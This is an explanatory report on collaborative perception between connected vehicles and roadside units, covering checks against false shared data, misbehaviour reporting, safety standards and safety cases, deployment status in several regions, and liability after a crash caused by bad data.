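Checking whether motion is physically plausible can expose some false features. A car that moves along its lane at 10 m/s while drifting sideways at 2.5 m/s should point about 14 degrees away from the lane. If its reported box still points straight ahead, the movement is suspicious. But an attacker could rotate the box too, and plausibility checks offer little protection against an attacker erasing objects, because an empty pavement is plausible.

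A car can settle some disputes over shared data by seeing the area itself, but often too late to replace the early warning, which typically gained 1.4 s in the CoSel tests. A later sighting still helps the car judge the sender's next message. It is weaker evidence against a false report of a pedestrian, who could have walked away in the meantime.

Zhang, Zhang and Mao discuss two ways to rely less on comparison. The ego vehicle could ignore shared data wherever its own view is good enough, which would stop attacks on vehicles in plain sight but leave hidden areas as vulnerable as before. A secure chip in the sending car could also prove that nobody has altered the car's software. They consider such a proof too slow for real-time use, and it would require new hardware in every car.

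### Reporting a dishonest car

A car that suspects a sender can ignore it immediately, but this doesn't warn other cars. Vehicle communication systems therefore plan for misbehaviour reporting, in which the car stores the suspicious signed messages with its own observations and sends them to a central authority when it has a connection. The authority compares reports from several cars and decides whether to exclude the sender.

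The authority can't act on a single report. Suppose one sender in 10,000 is dishonest, and a check flags 80% of dishonest senders and 5% of honest ones. Only about one in 600 flagged senders would be dishonest. If the authority waited for five independent cars to flag the same sender, about 99% of the senders it excluded would be dishonest. Real reports are not fully independent, because every receiver may flag an honest car with a loose sensor. Excluding that car until someone repairs it may still be right. An attacker with several valid certificates could also file false reports against an honest car.

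The authority then has to withdraw the sender's certificates, which is called revocation. Pseudonyms make this slower because, by design, no single organisation holds all the information that links them to a car. In the US design, the authority publishes a revocation list, and each receiver is protected only after downloading it. European policy has no such list for pseudonym certificates, so the authorities stop issuing new ones, and the car can continue to use those it has stored for up to three months.

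The table compares these times with the distance a car covers at 50 km/h.

| Response | Time | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| PoseGuard checks a frame | under 5 ms | under 0.1 m |
| ROBOSAC checks a frame | 48 ms | 0.7 m |
| SABER's test attacks run their course | 1 s | 14 m |
| PRBI settles with 20 cars | up to 50 s | 690 m |
| A European car's stored certificates run out | up to 3 months | |

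A report containing a signed object list is more useful as evidence than one containing a feature map, because the authority can compare the list directly with other cars' reports about the same place and time. To judge a feature map, the authority would need the same version of the neural network and possibly the features that the ego vehicle merged it with.

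## How could such a car be shown to be safe?

The best check on small false shifts caught only about half of them in road recordings, and every check works poorly when only one sender has a view. A carmaker that wants its cars to use shared data therefore has to show in advance that they stay acceptably safe when some of the data are wrong. Carmakers do this by following published standards and writing a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

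| Standard | Subject | Difficulty with shared data |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | faults in a vehicle's electronics and software | the faults may be in someone else's vehicle |
| ISO 21448 | hazards from a system that works as designed | each kind of sender brings new weaknesses |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | cybersecurity of road vehicles | the attacker may own an approved car |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | it leaves out how others develop their AI |
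| UL 4600 | safety cases for autonomous products | the maker lacks the sender's error rates |

The difficulties all arise because a collaborating vehicle is a component that the ego vehicle's maker did not build and cannot test, and that the ego vehicle may meet only once.

### Faults and integrity levels

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers begin with the "item", a system that carries out a function of the whole vehicle, such as emergency braking. For each malfunction in each driving situation, they rate how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how well people could avoid harm. Together, these ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A, the least strict, to D. If ordinary quality management is enough, the function gets no ASIL.

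5GAA's *Safety Treatment in Connected and Automated Driving Functions phase 2* (2025) gives the example of a garage's computers parking an empty car at up to 10 km/h. A malfunction there is rated level B because people walk in the garage during every trip, most of them could step aside, and injuries would be severe but probably survivable. A similar malfunction in remote driving on public roads was rated B to D. A left turn into the path of a hidden car would probably need C or D, because the injuries could be fatal and a driverless car has nobody at the wheel to correct it.

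The integrity level that shared data needs depends on how the receiving vehicle uses it. *Functional Safety for V2X use cases* (2021), from the radio-chip maker Autotalks, holds that a system that only alerts a driver needs no integrity level, but that any circuitry that controls the vehicle needs a safety analysis. The same broadcast may reach both kinds of receiver, so a sender can't know which level its data will need.

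Suppliers already build parts without knowing the finished vehicle. Under ISO 26262 they can treat such a part as a "safety element out of context" and write down what they assume about its use. ISO 21448 has a counterpart, and *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) explains that the carmaker checks the supplier's assumptions when it integrates the part. Two cars that meet at a junction have no integration stage in which to check each other's assumptions. 5GAA's report gives the example of a sender whose sensor was chosen for adaptive cruise control, which mainly has to measure vehicles ahead. The sensor's blind spots to the side don't matter for that function, but they do matter to a receiver that uses the data for lane keeping.

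ISO 26262 also lets engineers divide a strict requirement between two elements. For example, two level-B elements can together meet a level-D requirement, but only if they are sufficiently independent. Engineers therefore look for common-cause failures, in which one event disables both elements, and cascading failures, in which a failure in one causes the other to fail.

Feature fusion inherently allows a failure in one vehicle to cascade to another. Guo and colleagues found in closed-loop tests that a sender's bad features can erase an object the ego vehicle had detected on its own. A manufacturer could therefore hardly count the merged map as a second, independent channel. If the ego vehicle also decodes its own unmerged features and keeps every object found there, the cascade stops, and the manufacturer only has to analyse common-cause failures, in which one fault affects both channels.

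### Hazards without a fault

A car can misjudge a junction even when every part works. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that come from gaps in the specification or from technical limits, such as a detector that misses too many cyclists. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that such a weakness may cause dangerous behaviour only in particular circumstances, called a triggering condition. Low sun behind a cyclist could be one.

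This standard suits neural networks better than ISO 26262 does. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) points out that ISO 26262 implicitly assumes engineers can specify everything a system should do. Nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like to a lidar.

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them, and it aims to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025, *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*). According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), several of the standard's steps need statistics about real traffic, because engineers must know how often a scenario occurs before they can set an acceptable rate of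 failure.

A firm can collect test data on a single car by driving it. When cars share data, a combination of the weather, the sender's viewpoint, its software version and the delay on the radio link may trigger a failure. If a system passes $n$ independent trials without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about $3/n$, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. If cars share features, testing each of the 4,060 groups of three among 30 networks takes about 12 million trials. If they share object lists instead, testers can examine the 30 detectors separately, which takes 90,000 trials plus a test of the software that merges the lists.

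The two ISO standards also divide responsibility by the cause of an error, which the receiver can't see. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) assigns hardware, calibration and software faults mainly to ISO 26262 and environmental effects such as spray or fog to ISO 21448. Some cases, such as a cracked lens that lets in moisture, belong to both. If a roadside unit reports a car 3 m from its true position, the sensor's bracket may have slipped or fog may have distorted the depth estimate, and only the unit's owner has the records to find out which.

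### Attackers, AI components and the written case

Engineers using ISO/SAE 21434 list what an attacker could damage, trace the possible paths of attack, and rate each by how much harm it would do and how feasible it is. They then remove, reduce or accept the risk. The standard covers the electronics within road vehicles, so the ego vehicle's maker can use it to protect that vehicle's radio and software. But the data fabrication described earlier begins in another maker's car, which the ego vehicle's maker does not control.

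The possibility of an attack also undermines the use of probabilities. If a roadside unit misses 0.1% of cars at random, a safety engineer can multiply that rate by the chance that a car is coming. But an attacker who controls the unit can choose to omit the car that matters, so the result no longer estimates the risk. The maker then needs to show the limits on what a false message can make the car do.

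ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024, covers safety-related AI in production road vehicles. It deals with undesired vehicle behaviour caused by errors in AI elements. Its scope includes interactions with AI outside the vehicle that can affect safety, but not the development of that outside AI. A carmaker therefore has to consider how a roadside detector could affect its car's safety, while the detector's developer has to find guidance elsewhere or borrow from this document. By February 2026, ISO had marked the document for revision.

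UL 4600 lets the maker choose its tests but lists claims that a safety case should support. In the 2020 draft that Hoss and colleagues reviewed, a maker that claims acceptable perception has to give at least the rates of missed objects and false detections. The maker has neither figure for the other vehicles that send data to its car. *S2V2X* proposes treating the radio link as one more sensor with its own safety targets. This simplifies the safety argument, but the link's performance depends on which vehicle is sending, whereas a lidar model performs much the same in every car.

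Even with full cooperation, the evidence would be spread across several organisations. Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal (2026), in *UGAF-ITS*, describe a model update that starts in the cloud, changes how a roadside unit behaves and creates a risk in a vehicle. Three organisations then each hold only part of the record. An update like this could make the car's safety case out of date overnight without the carmaker knowing.

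### What a second viewpoint is worth

How much a second observer reduces missed hazards depends on whether its misses are independent of the car's. If the car and a collaborator each miss a hazard 1% of the time, and their misses are independent, both miss it in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of cases, or 0.01%, one hundredth of the rate for either alone.

Engineers often allow for shared failures with a factor $\beta$, the fraction of misses that have a common cause. With $q$ as the miss rate of each observer,

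$$P_{\text{both}} = \beta q + \big((1-\beta)\,q\big)^2 .$$

Suppose two observers each miss 1% of the time, and a tenth of those misses have a common cause. The chance that both miss is then 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.0011, or about 0.11%, which is about eleven times what it would be if their misses were independent. Almost all of that comes from the common causes, so reducing the observers' separate mistakes would barely help. To lower the figure much, both would have to get better at handling shared problems, such as fog or a type of vehicle missing from everyone's training data.

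The collaborator also has to be there. If one is present in a fraction $A$ of cases, the overall miss rate is

$$P = (1-A)\,q + A\,P_{\text{both}} .$$

| Collaborator present | Independent misses | A tenth of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 0.90% | 0.91% |
| 50% | 0.51% | 0.55% |
| 90% | 0.11% | 0.20% |
| always | 0.01% | 0.11% |

At 10% availability, the car still misses 0.91% of hazards, hardly better than the 1% it would miss alone. Availability limits the benefit while few vehicles are connected. Common-cause failures become the main limit only once collaborators are nearly always present, which for now is realistic only at junctions with permanent roadside units.

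Collective perception needs fewer equipped vehicles than position broadcasts do, as *The Role of Collective Perception and 5G NR-V2X Sidelink in Road Safety* (2026) also argues. If 6% of vehicles are connected, there is a 6% chance that an oncoming car broadcasts its own position. If three other vehicles can see it, the chance that at least one of them is connected is 1 − 0.94³, or 17%. That is nearly three times as high, but the ego vehicle still gets no help in five cases out of six.

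These calculations assume that both observers can see the hazard. For a pedestrian hidden behind a van, the car's own miss rate is 100%, so detection depends entirely on a collaborator. The overall miss rate is then 1% when a collaborator is present and 100% when none is.

### Limiting what the car takes on trust

A car's safety is easier to prove if its maker limits how it may use shared data. Methods for this range from a simple rule in the planner to formal certificates.

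#### Adding caution but never removing it

Under this rule, which CooperDrive already applies to speed, a shared report can make the car slow down or wait, but can't justify a move that the car's own sensors wouldn't support. The carmaker therefore doesn't have to prove the other vehicle's miss rate, which it can't get.

False reports of objects still cause needless braking. Suppose a car meets 50 collaborators an hour, and one meeting in 1,000 produces a false object in its path. The car then brakes needlessly once every 20 hours on average. In a fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, this happens 500 times a day, and some of those stops will happen in front of an inattentive driver.

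A gentler response reduces this harm. Suppose a car at 50 km/h receives an unconfirmed report and brakes at 2 m/s² for 1.4 s, the typical wait for confirmation in the CoSel tests. It slows to about 40 km/h. If its own sensors then confirm the hazard, it stops about 8 m sooner than if it had held its speed until confirmation and then braked equally hard. If the report was false, it has briefly slowed by 10 km/h. If the warning comes late, there is no time for this compromise, and the car must either brake hard or ignore the message.

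The rule also needs a definition of caution, because a car that stops after it has begun to cross the oncoming lane may be left broadside to traffic. Another vehicle's report should be able to keep the car from entering the lane, but once the car is in it, the planner has to compare stopping with finishing the turn.

The caution rule restricts the car more in manoeuvres that need proof of a clear road. Suppose a car overtakes a truck in 8 s at 25 m/s while another car approaches at the same speed. The two cars together cover 400 m. Under the rule, the car can overtake only once its own sensors can see that far, whatever the truck's sensors report. In 5GAA's version of this case, "see-through" overtaking, the truck sends video to a human driver, who decides whether to overtake. The driver still has to trust the capabilities the truck declares and any assessment of nearby vehicles that it sends.

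*CoSafe* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) goes much further and gives a roadside unit authority over the cars. Each car sends the unit its features, state and planned path. The unit predicts movements over the next three seconds and checks for collisions, ignored stop signals, deadlocks and stalled cars. It replaces the plans of only the cars it classifies as unsafe, with braking as a fallback. To resolve a deadlock, it tells one car to proceed, so its interventions can make cars less cautious as well as more cautious.

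In simulation with seven driving systems, CoSafe cut safety violations by 88% and raised the average driving score by 70%. But Wang and colleagues make its safety aim conditional on accurate shared perception and predictions, and on cars closely following their assigned paths. The roadside unit perceives traffic using CoBEVT-style feature fusion, and for connected cars it uses their self-reported positions and plans. Such a safety layer may well prevent many crashes, but a safety case that relies on it would have to show that the roadside unit is reliable.

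#### Certificates that depend on conditions

Conditional safety certificates (ConSerts) are an attempt to do at run time what a carmaker does when it integrates a part. *WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021) describes how they work. Experts check a system's safety argument during development and issue a certificate that lists guarantees and the conditions for each. Some conditions are demands on other systems, and others are "runtime evidences", checks with a yes-or-no result. When systems meet, onboard software works out which guarantees hold.

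In farming, for example, a towed implement can control the speed and steering of a tractor from another maker. There are too many possible combinations to analyse in advance. The table outlines what a certificate for a roadside unit at a junction might contain.

| Guarantee | Conditions at that moment | Use by the ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| reports vehicles and confirms which stretch of lane is free | clock and self-test correct, visibility above 150 m, camera angle checked against landmarks | wait, or count the stretch as free if the safety case allows it |
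| reports vehicles only | clock and self-test correct | slow down or wait |
| none | any check fails | ignore the data |

This approach addresses the right problem, because the laborious work is done before the vehicles meet. But Schneider and colleagues say ConSerts lack the required maturity, and ConSerts were still a research subject in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024), after more than ten years of work. Cars are also a harder case than tractors, which stay coupled to the same implement for a whole job. A certificate describes the software that the experts examined, and an attacker who alters that software afterwards may still be able to present the certificate.

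5GAA's *Safety Treatment in V2X Applications Phase 2* (2025) proposes something similar for road vehicles. The body that approves a vehicle type would check how its makers developed the sensors and software, then issue a certificate of trustworthiness. The car would send this certificate once, at the start of an exchange, and send changing facts separately, such as whether its sensors are working within the conditions they were designed for. Standard messages already include position accuracy, but not the health of the components that computed the data.

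Some of the obstacles are practical. Sending detailed evidence uses radio capacity, could reveal trade secrets and could help someone identify a car, and the sender would have to resend it whenever it changed its pseudonym. If the industry agreed on standard classes, the sender could send just a class identifier instead. Carmakers, road operators and approval authorities would also have to accept common rules for the certificates, which 5GAA says requires commercial and political will.

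#### Estimating reliability on the spot

The ego vehicle can also judge a collaborator by its recent behaviour. Müller, Gabb and Buchholz (2019), in *A Subjective-Logic-based Reliability Estimation Mechanism for Cooperative Information*, use subjective logic, a form of probability that keeps track of how much evidence lies behind an estimate. With $r$ observations in favour of a source and $s$ against it, belief $b$, disbelief $d$, uncertainty $u$ and the resulting probability $P$ that the source is reliable are

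$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+2},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2},\qquad P=b+\tfrac12 u .$$

With no evidence, the uncertainty is 1 and the probability is 0.5. Eight observations in favour and none against give a belief of 0.8, an uncertainty of 0.2 and a probability of 0.9. A source that was right 800 times out of 1,000 gets a probability of about 0.8 but an uncertainty of only 0.002. A planner could take this difference in uncertainty into account, which it couldn't do if it had only a single probability for each source.

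One method applies four tests to a roadside unit. It checks whether the unit's earlier predictions came true and whether the reported vehicles drive where vehicles normally drive in each lane. It compares the unit's list of objects with the car's own detections and counts a missing object heavily against the unit. Finally, it looks for the car itself in the list, since the car knows it should be there, and compares the reported position with the car's own estimate. In road experiments, the estimate combining these tests separated faulty from correct data by a large margin.

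One meeting, however, provides little evidence. A car at 50 km/h covers the last 100 m before a junction in 7.2 s, enough for 72 map checks at ten a second. Consecutive checks mostly repeat each other, so Müller and colleagues give each a weight of only 0.1. By their formulas, 72 successes in a row raise the probability from 0.5 to about 0.86. That is useful for spotting a broken unit but far short of the proof needed for pulling out in front of hidden traffic. The map check also relies on reference data that engineers record when they install the unit, so this run-time method still depends on earlier testing. It is not designed to stop attackers, who could send correct data only for the area that both can see.

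#### Honest uncertainty and age limits

A confidence value helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that objects reported with 90% confidence exist about 90% of the time. *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats both calibration and timeliness as conditions for using shared perception as evidence in safety decisions.

Conformal prediction can put a guaranteed error margin around a reported position. Suppose engineers record 999 objects reported by a roadside unit, measure how far each report was from the truth, and sort the errors. If the 990th smallest is 0.8 m, the car can draw a margin of 0.8 m around the next reported position, and the true position will lie inside it at least 99% of the time. The method makes no assumption about how the errors are distributed, but it does assume that the new case comes from the same conditions as the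 recorded ones, in random order. A different sender, a first snowfall or an attacker breaks that assumption. The margin also applies only to reported objects, so it gives no protection against a car that the unit missed.

Age limits are easier to justify, because the car can calculate them from what it plans to do. Suppose a collaborator confirms that a stretch of lane of length $L$ is free, measured back from the point where the ego vehicle will cross. The message is $\tau$ old, the crossing takes a time $T$, and nobody is likely to approach faster than $v_{\max}$. The lane stays clear long enough if

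$$L \ge v_{\max}\,(T+\tau).$$

For a four-second turn, a top traffic speed of 20 m/s and data 0.3 s old, the free stretch has to be at least 86 m long. If 100 m is confirmed free, the data may be up to one second old. A fixed limit such as VeriFuse's 300 ms doesn't account for the length of the view or the speed of the traffic. The formula fails if vehicles can enter the stretch from a side road or a parking bay, so it suits only some junctions.

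### A safety case for one left turn

For example, a driverless car in right-hand traffic may need to turn left at a junction without a green arrow, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. A truck stopped in the opposite turning lane hides the lane beside it, where oncoming traffic drives straight on. The car needs about 4 s to start and clear that lane. In that time, an oncoming car covers 56 m at the speed limit, or 80 m if it is speeding at 20 m/s.

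The truck may be a poor source of data about the danger, because its forward sensors face the ego vehicle and the danger comes from behind the truck. A vehicle following the truck or a roadside unit on a pole would have a better view.

The ego vehicle can also improve its own view. Say its roof sensor is 8 m from the truck's front corner and 1.5 m inside the line of the truck's side, and the middle of the oncoming lane is 2.25 m beyond that line. By similar triangles, it can see a car in the middle of that lane up to

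$$8 \times \frac{1.5+2.25}{1.5} = 20\ \text{m}$$

away. If it moves sideways until the sensor is 0.25 m inside the line, the distance grows to 80 m. With half a metre between the truck and the lane marking, and a car 1.8 m wide, this puts the car's edge about 15 cm into the oncoming lane. A patient car can therefore make this turn without any help.

The safety case could use shared data in two ways. In the cautious version, a report of an oncoming car makes the ego vehicle wait, but the vehicle still turns only when its own sensors have a clear view. In the permissive version, a report that the road is clear lets it turn without creeping forward.

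| Claim | Evidence available today | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions: the car turns safely with no shared data | driverless services already operate without sharing | the maker has to test this junction type |
| Both: shared data cannot erase the car's own detections | designs with separate object lists | fused features need a second, unmerged decoder |
| Both: false reports cause tolerable delays | simulated false-alarm counts | few rates from real traffic |
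| Permissive: the sender observes the whole stretch | free-space fields in the ETSI message | no proof that a free area is really free |
| Permissive: the sender almost never misses a vehicle | detection scores on data sets | far too few trials |
| Permissive: the data are recent and in the right place | timestamps, the self-position test | measured radio delays of 0.3 to 0.9 s |
| Permissive: a false "free" report cannot cause a crash | signatures, tests for false features | no second view to compare with |
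| Permissive: the claims survive software updates | proposals for certificates | the evidence is split between owners |

The cautious version needs only the first three claims, and a maker could probably support them with ordinary engineering work. It has modest benefits. The car doesn't edge into the lane when a collaborator has already reported traffic, and it has an extra chance to notice a motorcycle that its own sensors would miss. A log like CoSel's, which records which collaborator reported the road user that made the car wait, would help the maker keep the safety case up to date.

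The permissive version would not be safe enough. Suppose an oncoming car is in the hidden stretch in 20% of turns, and the roadside unit misses one such car in 1,000. One turn in 5,000 would then start in front of an oncoming car. A fleet that makes 10,000 of these turns a day would do this twice a day on average, though emergency braking by either car would prevent some of the crashes.

To bring the rate down to one turn in 10 million, the unit could miss only one hidden car in two million. By the rule used above, showing this would take about six million hidden cars without a miss. Carmakers can gather this evidence by having their cars log shared data without acting on it, then checking what emerges from behind the truck. A fleet that recorded 1,000 useful cases a day would need about 16 years, and a major software update to the unit could restart the count.

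A maker could combine the two versions by letting the car start the turn when it receives a report that the road is free, while its own sensors keep checking. Until those sensors had seen enough of the oncoming lane, the car would still have to be able to stop before entering it, so it would creep forward, which the permissive version was supposed to avoid.

Relying on permission from outside the car is easier to defend in 5GAA's parking garage, where the operator's sensors cover the whole driving area and the car has no one in it and travels at no more than 10 km/h. The garage sends a new driving permission every 100 ms, and the car moves at most 28 cm in that time. If a permission failed to arrive, the car could stop in about 2 m, assuming the same reaction time and brakes as in the earlier examples.

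## What is on the road today, and who answers for bad data?

In the parking garage, one operator is responsible for every sensor the car relies on. On a public road, the data come from whichever cars and roadside units are in range, and their owners have not agreed on who pays if the data are wrong. This has seldom mattered so far because the equipment in use sends much simpler data than the research systems do.

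### Products and pilots

About 2.5 million cars in Europe can exchange messages directly by radio, and there are around 3,000 roadside units, according to figures a Toyota engineer gave at a congress in April 2026 (reported by Traffic Technology Today). Most of the cars are Volkswagens. *45.000 fewer crashes. It starts with a signal* (2025), from Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, puts the number built at 2.3 million. These cars use Wi-Fi-based radio, with a range of up to 800 m, to broadcast their position and warn of hazards such as emergency braking or a broken-down car. Object lists were added to the European standards recently, and Boban and colleagues say the industry has so far focused mainly on status broadcasts.

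Some of these cars can already slow down in response to received data. According to Volkswagen's *A milestone for greater road safety*, the optional Travel Assist, which controls speed and distance, can slow the car for the end of a traffic queue before it is visible. The car can also use radio data to adjust acceleration during assisted lane changes. The driver still has to supervise, and Volkswagen describes no emergency braking or steering that relies on received data. CARIAD's claim that partial braking could prevent 80% of crashes comes from the simulations by Zimmermann and colleagues.

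Many of the European roadside units are also in regular service. According to Volkswagen, the German motorway operator has equipped over 1,000 roadworks trailers, and Austria has units throughout its motorway network.

Toyota has sold connected cars in Japan since 2015. Its ITS Connect system uses a different radio band from European cars, 760 MHz, so it can't communicate with them. Cruise control uses acceleration data from an equipped car ahead to keep a steadier gap. At some junctions, roadside sensors detect oncoming cars and pedestrians, and the car warns a driver who is about to turn across their path. This is a simple form of collaborative perception, but the car only uses it to warn the driver.

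In China, roadside equipment has spread faster than equipped cars. TechInsights' *China C-V2X* (2026) reports more than 11,000 roadside units but fewer than 30 production models with a C-V2X radio, and estimates that around 4% of vehicles had one in 2025. A market report sold by GII Korea estimates that about 500,000 new cars were equipped in 2024, or 2.21% of the market. If the 4% also refers to new cars, the equipped share of all cars on the road is far lower.

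US drivers have less to choose from. From 2017 to 2019, Cadillac sold one sedan with the older Wi-Fi-based radio. Road agencies run most of the current projects. In 2025 Atlanta became the first "Day One Deployment District", an area with a common basic set of C-V2X messages, according to 5GAA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). ITS America, the US association for transport technology, surveyed agencies for its *Future of V2X in 5.9 GHz Report*. Of those surveyed, 67% gave priority to warnings about wrong-way drivers, 63% to warnings of collisions at intersections, and only 26% to sharing sensor data.

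Sharing sensor data between cars is still at the demonstration stage. In Paris, two vehicles shared sensor data over a direct 5G link and triggered a warning about a crossing pedestrian. 5GAA's *C-V2X continues to drive the automotive transformation* presents this as a first on the road. Feature maps are still shared only in research, because the standard European and US messages have no field for them.

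### Why so few cars meet an equipped partner

If a share $p$ of cars has a compatible radio and cars meet at random, the chance that both cars in a meeting can communicate is

$$P = p \times p = p^2.$$

Europe's 2.5 million equipped cars are about 1% of the roughly 250 million cars in the EU. The table shows that the chance of a useful meeting grows slowly at first as more cars are equipped.

| Share of cars equipped | Meetings in which both are equipped |
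|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |
| 4% | 0.16% (1 in 625) |
| 25% | 6.25% (1 in 16) |
| 50% | 25% (1 in 4) |
| 71% | 50% (1 in 2) |

When an equipped car meets another car, the chance that the other is also equipped is $p$, so the first buyers get almost nothing from one another. The chance varies by place, because Volkswagens are more common in Germany than in Portugal. Volkswagen's customers also have to switch the radio function on. If only half do, the effective share of equipped cars halves, and the chance that both cars in a meeting can exchange data falls to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

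New cars replace about 4% of the EU's fleet each year, so reaching the 71% in the last row would take about 18 years even if every new car had a radio from tomorrow. TechInsights forecasts about 25% in China by 2030, but only if the government tightens its requirements.

A roadside unit needs only one equipped car, so the chance that a meeting is useful is $p$, the share of cars that are equipped, instead of $p^2$. When that share is 1%, a meeting at a junction with a roadside unit is 100 times as likely to be useful as a meeting between two cars. This favours starting with roadside units, but someone has to pay for them before many cars can use them.

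### What governments have tried

The United States came closest to requiring the radios. In December 2016, the regulator NHTSA proposed that all new cars and light trucks broadcast their position and speed by short-range radio, phased in from 2021. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in 2023. By then, the FCC had given most of the radios' spectrum to other uses.

Voluntary commitments have not filled the gap. US carmakers pledged to deploy five million radios and devices by the end of 2025, according to ITS Digest's *Auto Industry Commits to Deploy 5 Million V2X Radios and Devices*. Yet the U.S. Department of Transportation's 2024 deployment plan, *Saving Lives with Connectivity*, aims for only two carmakers to commit to equipped vehicles by the 2028 model year. It also aims for radio coverage of 20% of the National Highway System by 2028 and all of it by 2036. The department states that these targets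 do not imply a legal requirement or dedicated federal money. Some grants exist, including $60 million for projects in Utah, Arizona and Texas, according to RCR Wireless' *DoT releases national V2X plan*.

The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, commented on a draft of the plan that regulatory uncertainty since 2018 had led industry and other agencies to lose faith. Agencies and companies can now deploy C-V2X without temporary waivers, according to ITS America's *FCC Releases Second 5.9GHZ Report and Order* (2024), which removes one obstacle. The remaining obstacle is that road agencies hesitate to invest until carmakers commit, and carmakers have little reason to commit while few roads are equipped.

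The EU tried to set common rules instead of requiring radios. The European Commission adopted detailed specifications in 2019, but they never entered into force because the Council, which represents the member states, objected. The Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) describes a new attempt, with a first workshop in June 2025 and a supporting study due to start in 2026. C-Roads, a platform of road authorities from 16 member states and other countries, published a harmonised message profile in September 2025. Several countries run services based on common specifications that have no backing in EU law.

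China relies on pilot cities. Caixin Global's *Vehicle-Road-Cloud Integration Pilot Program to Include 20 Cities* (2024) reported a plan to link vehicles, roadside equipment and cloud computers, with a unified framework by 2026. In January 2026, according to Internet Info Agency (2026), a draft standard for grading roadside equipment was ready for public comment, and ten functions, including cooperative emergency collision avoidance, were considered ready for wide use. Carmakers have been slower, and All About Industries' *China* reports that the initial cost has led them to wait and see. China Daily's *Smart cars, roads and online cloud integration urged to improve safety* reports that Wuhan has chosen a "thin network" limited to key junctions and highways.

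#### Points in crash-test ratings

Safety ratings put some pressure on carmakers even without a law. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) gives up to 3 of its 40 vehicle assistance points for sharing local hazards. A car can earn 2.5 of those by exchanging hazard data through the mobile network and a shared cloud. Adding direct radio earns only another half point, which is a weak incentive to install it. The car has to inform the driver in time, and it earns no points here for braking.

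For most hazards, the sender reports only its own condition or its surroundings, such as a breakdown or poor weather. Roadworks and objects on the road are exceptions, because a car would have to detect them with its sensors. So the European rating already rewards a small amount of shared perception.

5GAA reports that China's 2027 rating programme is exploring warnings triggered by C-V2X, and that Europe is considering 2029 ratings that reward cars for intervening based on received data. 5GAA also acknowledges that many scenarios first need further validation and better test methods.

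### Following responsibility after a crash

Suppose car A drives past steam from a manhole, and its detector reports the steam as a stopped car. A roadside unit receives A's object list and merges it into its own message, which the European standard allows. Driverless car B gets both messages, counts them as two independent sightings and brakes hard on a clear road. A van hits it from behind and injures B's passenger.

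In Europe, a motor insurer would normally pay the passenger first. The van driver may be partly to blame for following too closely, and the insurers would then dispute the rest of the liability. The EU's new product liability directive, (EU) 2024/2853, will affect that dispute, but it covers only products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The 2.5 million cars already on the road remain under rules from 1985, which don't mention software.

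#### The receiver's maker

Under the new directive, an injured person must show damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless. Software counts as a product. When a court judges whether car B was defective, it must consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to the car. A maker could foresee that a roadside unit might repeat another car's report, so if car B counts one report twice, that looks like a defect.

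Car A's mistake doesn't reduce what the receiving car's maker owes the passenger, although the maker can try to recover money from others afterwards. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules put most of the pressure on the receiving car's maker, which also decides how far the car trusts a message.

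#### The sender

The directive doesn't treat information as a product, so the false message isn't legally defective. But the detector in car A is software, and its maker could be liable if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. One false detection hardly proves that, because every detector makes some. The claim would be stronger if car A reported steam as cars every winter.

The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *Driving Trust, Interoperability and Progress of C-ITS for safety, ADAS & AD* describes the group's "triggering conditions", rules for when a car may send each type of hazard warning. An investigator can check whether car A met them. Feature maps have no comparable rules. Car A's encoder could work perfectly with its own decoder and still produce wrong results with car B's, and each maker could argue that its product was sound.

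The owner of car A only left the car's transmitter on. Some countries hold a car's keeper liable for harm caused by its operation even if the keeper was not at fault, but it is unclear whether broadcasting data counts as operating the car.

#### The road operator and the certificate authority

The liability of a road operator that buys a roadside unit depends mostly on national law about negligence and public roads, which differs between countries. The operator could be at fault, for instance, if it ignored a camera that had been knocked out of position. If it substantially modified the unit, say by installing its own fusion software, the directive could treat it as a manufacturer. According to the European Commission's report, liability provisions belong in the specifications for each type of service, but the V2X specifications never entered into force.

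The certificate authority has the best defence, because it certified that car A was allowed to send object lists, and this was true. It might be liable if it had certified a device that failed the approval tests, or ignored repeated reports about car A.

| Party | What would make it responsible | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of car B | the car treats one report as two | B's log of received messages and its fusion software |
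| Maker of car A | a detector that often invents cars | A's sensor data and test records |
| Road operator | poor maintenance or its own modifications | maintenance and software records |
| Certificate authority | wrong approval or ignored reports | approval files and misbehaviour reports |

#### If the message was a lie

An attacker who fabricated the stopped car would be responsible, but may be impossible to find or unable to pay. Under the directive, a third party's act doesn't reduce the maker's liability if the product was also defective. The passenger would therefore have to show that car B should have resisted the attack.

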